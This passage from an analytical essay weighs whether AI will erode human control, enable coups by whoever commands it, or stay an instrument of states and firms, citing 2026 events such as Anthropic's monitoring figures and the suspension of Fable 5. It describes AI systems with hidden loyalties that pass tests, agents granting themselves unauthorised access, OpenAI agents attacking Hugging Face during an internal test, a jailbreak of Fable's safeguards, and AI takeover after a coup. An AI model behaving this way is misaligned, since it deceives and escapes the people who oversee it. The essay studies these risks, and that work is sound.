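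The shareholders still receive dividends and vote, but they vote based on reports that software wrote about contracts no person has read. Christiano imagines investors surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they are having an effect when they are not. If the shareholders sold their shares, that would change who owns the company but not how it operates. If they forbade it to trade with automated partners, it would lose its supplier and its customers. If they closed it, a competitor would take over its orders.

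Each owner can therefore still take back the power delegated to the software, but gains little by doing so alone. The owners have lost the ability to change the industry, and would regain it only if most of them acted together or a government acted for them.

Critch goes much further, describing companies that eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen people need, until humanity dies out. Christiano has objected that this doesn't follow if each company's AI really serves its shareholders. Such a company could trade as quickly as any other and still give them the profits, and if food ran short, its AI would work to secure it. Critch answers that boards will hold fewer of the meetings at which they correct their AI, because the meetings slow the company down. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. This is a believable account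 of how oversight weakens, but it explains extinction much less convincingly, because shareholders who were running out of oxygen would have a strong reason to agree.

### How much work AI now leads

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, an AI company that measured its own work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, using a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. It found no area in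 which Claude works fully autonomously, which would mean choosing the problem, solving it and putting the solution into use with no person involved.

On this evidence, people keep the final say, but software does most of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it went ahead and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed around 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a person. Few of the flagged cases may have been serious, but the people in charge still rely on AI to pick out what deserves their attention.

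Companies now want to reduce human checking because it slows work down. Anthropic found that its staff's review of code had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August the company made automatic approval the default for many subscribers to its programming tool, Claude Code. The Daily AI Digest, a newsletter, reports that users had been approving 97% of the tool's requests, and that Anthropic's study of 1,053 people found automatic approval at least as safe. If the study is right, removing the human check was sensible. Kulveit and colleagues expect control to erode through changes like this, which each look reasonable to the people making them.

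There is good reason to treat the company's figures with caution. METR (2026), the evaluation group, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported its conclusion. It had particular doubts about a survey of how staff used the models, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. The September figures use work records instead of that survey, but Anthropic still chose the records and published the result. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Even if the figures are accurate, they are weak evidence about hospitals, courts or building firms, because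 automation of this kind should appear first in an AI laboratory.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so a person was still accountable for the office. The appointment is better evidence that a government is willing to openly hand decisions to an AI system than that it has transferred any power to it. A program with no formal title could have more influence if it ranked bids for officials who were too busy to check them.

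### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He objects that all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse and none slows the process down. The scenarios also treat people as onlookers, he argues, when in reality people interpret what is happening, form movements and fight back, sometimes violently.

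Jedlička mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to reassert it. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and movements of people it has displaced.

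He also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over both companies and public debate. He therefore expects several paths, some of which may reverse. Fear of advanced AI could also redirect its development before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". The events of September 2026 lend this some support. Ghaffary reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development after a prominent resignation and a run of bad news. President Trump, however, called the fears a hoax and rejected new rules.

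Jedlička is right that institutions are unlikely to slip out of human control smoothly and without opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and argue that a state with advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop unrest before it became dangerous. They also point out that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that do not. National differences protect people only if the more careful countries can stay prosperous and defend themselves.

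Jedlička's historical cases partly support the gradual argument. He concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed scripts. Resistance is most likely to succeed while people can still withhold something, so its timing is very important. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an uprising, and that people could still lose control permanently. His critique therefore gives good reason to expect conflict, but it does less to show that people would win.

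### Whether owners and voters can reverse it

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system they are using, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent loss of control therefore has to explain how each of these would fail, not just show that AI does a growing share of the work.

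In the discussion of Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman goes further and says he thinks a long period of drifting, half in control, would be unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI systems, he expects them to use those systems to build better ones and to undo much of the damage, such as manipulation by social media companies chasing clicks. If they have already lost the ability to undo it, he expects them to lose nearly everything. Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano said he too thought people would probably align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. His essay describes what he expects if they fail.

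Shulman's objection is strong against drift caused by bad measures of success, because a good AI adviser could point out that a company's profits came from deceiving its customers. It is weaker against drift caused by competition, because the owner of the window company may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to stop without losing business to competitors. Knowing about the problem helps only if it makes competitors more likely to agree to stop, or legislators more likely to pass a law. It might well do so, since AI could also help people negotiate and check that others were keeping their promises.

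In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how people might lose the chance to reverse course. He imagined them delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to dismantle it. This second obstacle assumes that the AI systems would resist, which Kulveit and colleagues do not assume. If the systems did not resist, the remaining obstacle would be the cost of replacing them. A country that depended on AI for its food, electricity and defence could not switch it off all at once, but could replace it in stages if the country had kept the necessary skills and equipment. Whether delegation stays reversible therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone pays to maintain those skills and equipment while they are not needed.

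### An AI representative for everyone

If AI makes organisations more capable, people could also use AI of their own. A personal AI representative might read contracts, negotiate wages, follow legislation and warn its user about policies that would hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such "AI delegates" because they could help people keep up with dealings that would otherwise move too fast for them.

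Kulveit has since argued that AI representatives would help people only slightly, because companies and governments will have them too and can pay for more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but the lawyers on both sides are human, and a clever individual sometimes wins. He fears that a person with a cheap AI model would lose much more reliably to a company with an expensive one. Companies would also find it easier to coordinate, because a company's AI systems can share information and follow one strategy, whereas millions of personal representatives would serve people who want different things.

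How serious this is depends on how much extra intelligence helps in a dispute. It may help a great deal in negotiating a complicated merger, but probably very little in checking whether a landlord has returned a deposit, once the tenant's AI knows the law well enough. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of bargaining between parties of unequal ability, and thinks that supporters of representatives should be especially keen to develop one. Governments could narrow the gap, for instance by paying for everyone's representative or by limiting the computing power each side may use in court.

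He concludes that people would need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. But he and his colleagues expect states to become less responsive as they need their citizens less, so citizens would have to secure that commitment while their governments still depend on them.

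## The view that the people who command AI will hold the power

AI systems that reliably obey would strengthen whoever commands them. The new power might then be a person, company or government using AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to gradually stop serving people once they need fewer of them, but other writers think somebody will deliberately exploit this reduced need for people.

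*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Its lead author, Tom Davidson, is a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He and his co-authors argue that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy if AI did the work that coups have always needed soldiers and officials to do. They are most concerned about AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

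### Why rulers have needed so many people

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the ministries running. Any of them can obstruct him without open rebellion by staying at home or asking for the order in writing. Soldiers who doubt that a coup will succeed also have a reason to hold back, to avoid being on the losing side, and their hesitation makes failure more likely.

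In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. A general later testified that he had been ordered to drag them out and had not done it. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups.

In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson explains how this restraint works inside a government. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. If an order's legality is doubtful, as it might be with a mass surveillance programme, officials will probably question it and take their time. He thinks AI could remove this restraint because developers may be able to program AI systems for "complete obedience".

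Rulers and billionaires also find it hard to turn money into work. People have particular skills and dislike some jobs, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and a new generation of workers takes decades to raise. Hadshar told Qureshi in a December 2025 podcast interview that none of these limits applies to AI. Anyone with enough money and compute could start more copies immediately, although a shortage of chips would slow them down. She therefore expects wealth and power to produce each other much faster than they do now.

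This argument depends on AI that can replace most of the staff of an army or a ministry. Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its then-current level. The agents of late 2026 are more capable but still need help with many tasks that take a researcher an afternoon, so the argument is a forecast about later systems.

### Workforces loyal to one leader

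A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. This could begin without a plot. An army might buy autonomous drones because its enemies have them, then automate supply and surveillance to save money. Somebody has to decide whose orders the machines will follow, and the commander-in-chief is an obvious choice. As the number of human soldiers falls, their refusal to follow orders matters less. If the leader then cancels an election, there may be nobody who can stop him.

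Developers could provide some legal protection by training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as good soldiers should. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules of this kind. A machine that reliably refused might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But courts can take weeks to decide what is lawful, and a coup may be over in a night. Whoever controls the training could also remove the rule, so it would protect people only if no leader could change it alone.

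Giving the developer control over what the machines refuse creates a different problem. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense broke with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* says the company held that its systems were not reliable enough to work without a human in the loop, and that its executives were best placed to judge this. The essay objects that in a constitutional republic only the democratic process may decide how the state uses violence.

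Both sides had a point. A few executives have a veto over the armed forces if their company decides what an army's AI will refuse, but nobody has one if the president can remove the refusals. A legislature could avoid both outcomes by writing the refusals into law and giving courts or inspectors access to the systems. These safeguards would be slow to set up and would have to be in place before the army came to depend on AI.

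### Loyalties hidden inside AI systems

The people who build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves. It would pass its tests and behave normally for years, then act for them when the time came. An honest government might buy such a system and put it in charge of weapons without knowing that the head of an AI company, or a foreign state, could take control of the weapons.

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a secretly loyal model might pass its loyalty on, and very few people would need to know about it. Hadshar thinks detection would be especially hard if one company were far ahead, because outsiders would have to inspect its systems with weaker tools. She also imagines a use of hidden loyalty that falls short of a coup, in which a company called Apex supplies AI advisers to the council that runs America's AI programme. The advisers slant their risk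 assessments and recommendations in Apex's favour. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and he gives up.

Many countries divide their armed forces so that no single commander controls all of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that governments similarly buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's drones turned on the government, the others' could defend it. This is a good defence against one corrupt supplier, but it would work less well if all the suppliers had used the same leading model to write their software, since their systems could all have acquired the same hidden loyalty.

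Hacking could also defeat divided control. An attacker with a large enough advantage could disable most of a country's military systems and seize power with the few he controlled, much as a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. But breaking into many different systems on the same day is much harder than breaking into one, and a failed attempt would expose the plot. Hadshar accepts that these scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes that armed forces will be careful, but fears that war or rivalry would make them rush.

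### Exclusive access to the best systems

A group that alone had access to the strongest AI could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, break into computers and persuade people, even if the group had no army to start with. Hadshar compares such a group to a company whose workforce suddenly grows a hundredfold while its competitors stay the same size. She mostly expects the group to use soft methods, such as turning the public against its opponents or offering them deals that keep them quiet.

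Competition among developers should make this difficult. If several companies sell models of similar ability, none has exclusive access to that ability, and a government threatened by one company can turn to another. Hadshar agrees that strong commercial competition could spread AI's benefits widely and make society more equal.

Davidson argues that a small lead might quickly become a large one. Once AI can do AI research, it could improve its own software without new chips or data centres, so people outside the company might not notice. He suggests that ten years of progress might fit into one. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. He estimates a roughly even chance that this process would avoid serious bottlenecks, but the estimate is his judgement rather than a measurement.

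The leading company might also keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them. Companies may also restrict access for safety, and Davidson gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic declined to release widely because it was so good at hacking. The decision may well have been right, but he warns that many such decisions could leave a very powerful technology in the hands of a few hundred or a few thousand people. Hadshar would give legislators, courts and investigative journalists access to the best systems too, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of public life that has them.

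Hadshar thinks the best objection to her view is that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so has every reason to unite against it. She replies that events may move too fast, that people may mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption, and that war or unemployment may distract them. Rising returns on capital could also make many of the elite rich enough to stop objecting. Elections might continue, with candidates competing to offer the most generous state payments while a few owners of AI decided foreign policy.

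The reply about money is the most convincing, because it does not require anyone to be fooled. The suggestion that people will fail to notice the danger looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to slow development, according to GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026). However, noticing the danger did not give these employees the power to stop it.

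### Companies that rival states

The political scientist Ian Bremmer has argued since 2021 that the largest technology companies are becoming powers in their own right. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he writes that territorial states have dominated international relations since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, but that a few companies now have enough control over societies, economies and national security to challenge them. He calls a world shaped by both states and such companies "technopolar".

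His best example comes from the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied Starlink satellite terminals that kept the country online. When Ukraine later asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, he refused. A private citizen was thus deciding what a state at war could do, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

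In 2021 Bremmer wondered whether companies would displace governments or governments would regain control. In his fullest later statement, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he argues that the two are merging. He describes an America where a handful of technology leaders influence public policy and a China where the Communist Party directs the companies. He calls this a paradox because people expected digital technology to spread power, but it is helping to centralise power. By August 2026 he was also warning that almost nobody was governing AI.

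Musk is again one of his main examples. He spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over federal agencies. But that authority was delegated. Musk left the government in May 2025 and fell out with Trump within days. He had much more independence with Starlink, because Ukraine had no other supplier. A company has the most power over a state when it provides something essential that the state cannot quickly get elsewhere.

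AI could become that kind of product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes an "AI black hole", in which governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually, they could withhold their systems from a country, which would have an effect like a national strike.

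Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and acknowledges that it depends on how easily competitors can catch up. The companies have the money to be important. In February 2026, OpenAI researchers said private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. But that comparison excludes the countries that matter most, and the United States in particular can discipline its own companies. According to the Hudson Institute, it did so in 2026 by restricting access to two of Anthropic's models.

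Smaller countries have no such hold over American firms. Davidson thinks the United States may end up controlling most of the world's strongest AI. Its allies would then need access to American systems for their own security, and would depend on both the companies and the government that supervises them.

### Personal agents and the largest technology companies

Most people will encounter this kind of power through everyday software, such as programs that book their holidays. Von Thun argued in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026) that personal AI agents will strengthen companies that are already dominant. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

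He argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so a developer cannot rely on a better model to keep its customers. An agent is harder to leave than a chatbot because it has learned its user's preferences and can act through her bank, calendar and email, and a competitor's agent would have to start again. Large technology companies can also build agents into products people already use, as Google does with Search and Android and Meta does with WhatsApp and Instagram, and can restrict competitors' access to those products.

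A company whose agent stood between most buyers and sellers could charge high commissions and collect data from both. Its users could not tell whether the agent recommended a hotel because it suited them or because the hotel had paid. This would be a commercial version of the hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear in weapons, and it would require no technical breakthrough.

Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive and that most of the harm has not yet happened. He wants governments to make switching easy, stop large companies from favouring their own agents, ban invasive surveillance and require agents to act in their users' interests. These remedies depend on governments still being more powerful than the companies. If they are, agents will increase the companies' market power without making the companies independent of governments. The risk to democracy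 would be greater if the same agents also chose what most voters read about the companies and the politicians who regulate them.

### A ruler who cannot check his own systems

All these scenarios assume that alignment largely succeeds, at least in the sense that AI does what its commander wants. This assumption separates them from the claim that AI itself will become a power. If an AI system helps a general seize a country and then keeps control for itself, the general was wrong to trust it and the AI has become the ruler.

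A ruler who replaced his army and civil service with AI might end up in a weak position even if he commanded it successfully. To take back power, he would have to know that something was wrong, give an order that somebody would carry out, and have another way to run the country. But his information would come from the AI, which would also have to enforce any order against itself, and the officers and officials who could have replaced it would be gone. The AI might obey him for the rest of his life, but he would have no protection if it stopped.

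Sultan as-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built up a corps of mamluks, slave soldiers who depended on him and had few other ties in the country. Within months of his death in 1249, they killed his son and took power, which they held until 1517. A well-aligned AI system would lack the mamluks' ambitions, but its makers would still have to decide whom it should obey when the ruler died or lost his mind, and rivals would have strong reasons to interfere with that decision.

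The ruler could protect himself by using AI systems from different makers to check one another, or by keeping some human soldiers and engineers. But independent makers and human staff would then regain some leverage over him. Unless he could fully trust AI to supervise AI, he would have to either share power with other people or depend on machines he could not control.

### Whether rule by a few people would be better than rule by AI

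An AI takeover could be worse than a human one because a misaligned system might have no use for people. Even a cruel dictator usually wants people around, if only to admire or serve him. He probably cares about someone, and he can change his mind. 80,000 Hours, for which Hadshar wrote her survey, ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem and places concentration of power among people near the top of its list.

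Carvalho thinks tyranny by the people who control AI may not be much better than an AI catastrophe. Elites have so far needed everyone else's labour, but once machines could supply everything elites wanted, elites might see no reason for the rest of humanity to exist. This is possible, but it assumes that elites would be remarkably indifferent to other people. In an economy that rich, one moderately generous member of the elite could feed everyone. The more likely harm is that people would depend on such generosity to live and could do nothing if it ended.

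Human rule could arguably be worse than rule by AI. People who are willing to seize a country are unlikely to be kind, and human rulers can be vengeful in ways that an indifferent machine would not be. An AI system that took power might keep some of the decency its makers had tried to teach it, but the takeover would mean that this training had failed in an important respect, so it would be unwise to rely on the rest. The strongest reason to fear an AI takeover more is that it could cause human extinction. Nobody knows enough about such a system's motives to say whether it would govern any survivors worse than a dictator would.

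The two dangers are also connected. A comment on the online announcement of *AI-Enabled Coups* says that if AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that alignment was working. But the commenter thinks that attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

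Measures against one danger can make another worse. If a country merged its AI companies into a single project, developers might feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but a very small group would control the best systems. Hadshar is sceptical of such a project and worried about a single international one. She prefers something like Intelsat, the body governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. An international organisation would give contracts to several competing developers. She is also cautious about relying on inspections for hidden loyalties, since stopping the head of a company from seizing power could improve the chances of a president who wanted to do the same.

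## The view that AI will remain an instrument of states and firms

Sceptics think AI will be a very important technology, but that its power will belong to the states and companies that use it. A president can replace his army with AI, or an economy can stop needing workers, only if AI becomes able to do most of the work and institutions hand that work over. Sceptics doubt that the handover will be quick, and they expect institutions to keep control of whatever they hand over.

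The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a better model changes nothing until companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt, and that people can steer the result at each stage. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, in laws, budgets and the need for other people's permission, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people can keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, restricted permissions and legal liability.

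The word "normal" has misled some readers. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, some of them unpredictable. They call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". In their account, AI remains an instrument if people use their many chances to keep it one.

### Why a more capable system need not be more powerful

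Capability is what a system could do if it had the opportunity, and power is what it can actually change. Chess programs have been better than any human player for about twenty years, but this has given them no power. A model might diagnose illnesses better than every doctor in a hospital, but it can prescribe drugs only if the hospital lets it, so its power to prescribe is delegated no matter how good it becomes.

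Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will outperform people at many real-world tasks by as much as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable. On forecasting, they argue that extra computation helps only a little once a good team has used the available data, because much of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

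Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, objected that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never assumed biology was the limit. People think with tools, including AI, so better AI improves human forecasters too. This is a fair answer as long as the person improves on the forecast the AI would make alone, rather than just signing it.

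The prediction about persuasion matters more to whether AI could gain power, because a system that could persuade people to act against their own interests could also persuade them to give it access. But the prediction covers only persuasion against people's interests, so an AI system that beat expert debaters or raised more money for charity would not strictly refute it. The donors, for example, might be happy to have given.

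### How quickly institutions change

Slow adoption gives an institution time to find a system's faults before it depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Even individuals can be slow to adopt new tools. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Their use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

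These examples are good evidence about hospitals, courts and ministries, but weaker evidence about organisations that can change quickly and have strong reasons to. Anthropic estimates that Claude came to lead about a quarter of its AI research within months. An army at war might also adopt AI quickly. Even if average adoption stayed slow, a few fast adopters could gain a great deal of power over everyone else, as writers such as Davidson and Hadshar fear.

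### Control without alignment

Most research on AI safety is about giving AI systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather assume that an AI system may be unreliable and limit the damage it can do. They think limiting the damage is possible without alignment, requires no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

An agent that orders supplies for a factory shows how this would work. The owner lets it spend at most £500 on an order and buy only from suppliers on a list. This follows the rule of "least privilege", that a program should get only the access its job requires. An accountant checks a sample of the orders every week, and if spending suddenly triples, the bank blocks the account until somebody investigates. The owner is legally liable for any harm the agent causes, so he has a reason to keep these limits in place. Even a badly designed or malicious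 agent could waste only a limited amount of money, so nobody needs to know what it is trying to do.

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of attempts to make AI safe through the model alone. In a 2024 essay, they compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, whether a request to find flaws in software is dangerous depends on who owns the software, and the model often lacks that information.

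The factory's limits work only as long as the agent cannot change them. Permissions on a computer are software, so an agent that is good at finding software flaws may be able to give itself access that nobody granted. Capability can therefore turn into power more directly in computing than in a hospital. The bank's limit is safer than the factory's own because the agent would also have to break into the bank's systems. The safest limits require a person to act, for example by signing for a delivery.

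### Large models as social technologies

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to regard AI models as agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what others have written and recorded. They place it in a series with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

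In Danzig's comparison, machines, bureaucracies and markets all make vast amounts of information usable by simplifying it. A large model does this with text and images, and can then produce summaries and new combinations on request. Farrell and his colleagues conclude that the useful questions about AI are the ones people have had to answer about earlier social technologies, such as who gains, who loses and which new institutions could correct the harm. Large models will need something comparable to the editors that print needed and the regulators that markets needed.

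This comparison explains well how a chatbot can contain so much knowledge without wanting anything, but it fits AI agents less well. Like a library, a language model that only answers questions sends no emails, but an agent built on the same model may send thousands in pursuit of a goal. Srivastava and Bullock start from the same comparison and reach almost the opposite conclusion. Scholars already treat governments and companies as nonhuman agents because they pursue goals and acquire resources, even when those goals differ somewhat from those of the people in them. Srivastava and Bullock think AI agents belong in the same group. A bureaucracy is both a social technology and an agent, and an AI system could be both too.

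After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a cruder form of the argument became popular, which held that there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that a company whose data is being stolen will not much care whether the thief is sentient. That is right, but Farrell and his colleagues can accept this, since markets have no intentions either and can still ruin people.

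### How public and private power mix

If AI remains an instrument, it still matters who controls it. Srivastava and Bullock distinguish two meanings of sovereignty that help to answer that question. As an institution, sovereignty is a status that states grant one another and guard closely. The largest technology companies are richer than most states, but none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. As a practice, sovereignty is the daily work of governing, and states have always done much of it with private help. During the Covid pandemic, health ministries traced infections through Apple's and Google's operating systems. The European Union regulates American technology companies as a threat to its "digital sovereignty" but also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud".

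Srivastava and Bullock argue that a company can become more important to government without the state losing power, because each may make the other stronger. They therefore expect states to seek control over AI and also to use it to govern. However, a state could keep its seat at the United Nations long after it became unable to collect taxes without one supplier's software. Srivastava and Bullock also accept that badly aligned agents might pursue goals that neither governments nor companies chose, so they argue more against companies replacing states than against AI becoming an actor.

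The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows that a state can penalize an AI company while still depending on it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while US forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

### How the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline

Three months later the government went further. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company called the order a misunderstanding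 but complied. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the move. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the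 risks.

The order's legal basis was thin. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

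It was also doubtful whether using Fable counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely does not, if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government might reply that foreign laboratories could obtain some of the technology through access alone, by training their own models on many of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules don't treat showing foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on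 23 June.

The government and Anthropic settled the matter before any court ruled on these questions. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after going offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was under similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

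This is strong evidence for the sceptical view, because it shows that Anthropic controls its own models only as long as the US government allows it. One letter, sent on disputed authority and without a detailed explanation, took a leading model offline worldwide in an evening. The company argued its case afterwards and gave the government more access than before.

The order worked because one American company held the weights. Nobody could have recalled Kimi K3 this way, since the Chinese company Moonshot published its weights that summer. The order also caused little disruption, because Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout and few organisations can have come to depend on Fable in three days. A government would hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that ran hospitals or air defences.

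The episode also does not show that states in general are in command. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the United States used export controls because they were "the sharpest sword" it had at short notice, and that it cut off its allies without considering them. European ministries had no more say than Anthropic did, and much less influence over when access came back. The executive can do this without going to court, which will hardly reassure people who worry about rulers commanding AI. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear process set out in law.

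Control of this kind can also have effects the government did not want. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had required companies to restrict their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. When Hugging Face came under attack in July, it could not use the best American models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones.

### The Communist Party and China's technology companies

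The Chinese state's authority over its companies is less open to dispute. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Srivastava and Bullock cite Ma's later removal and the state's limits on the data companies may use to train AI models as examples of the state forcing its technology companies into line. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is "little question" that the Communist Party is in command. The party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces.

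The companies' interests still differ from the party's at times. Ma's case, which concerned a payments business before AI agents, shows that the party can subdue a very rich man, but it leaves open whether the party can control an AI system. To do that, the party would have to rely on the company's engineers to keep control of the system first.

### What the incidents of 2026 weaken

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risks of AI arise in deployment rather than development, so policy should concentrate on deployment. However, the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test of models that OpenAI was still evaluating. One could reply that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But that would make the long chain on which the argument relies very short, because deployment would begin inside the laboratory, before customers, regulators or insurers could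 act.

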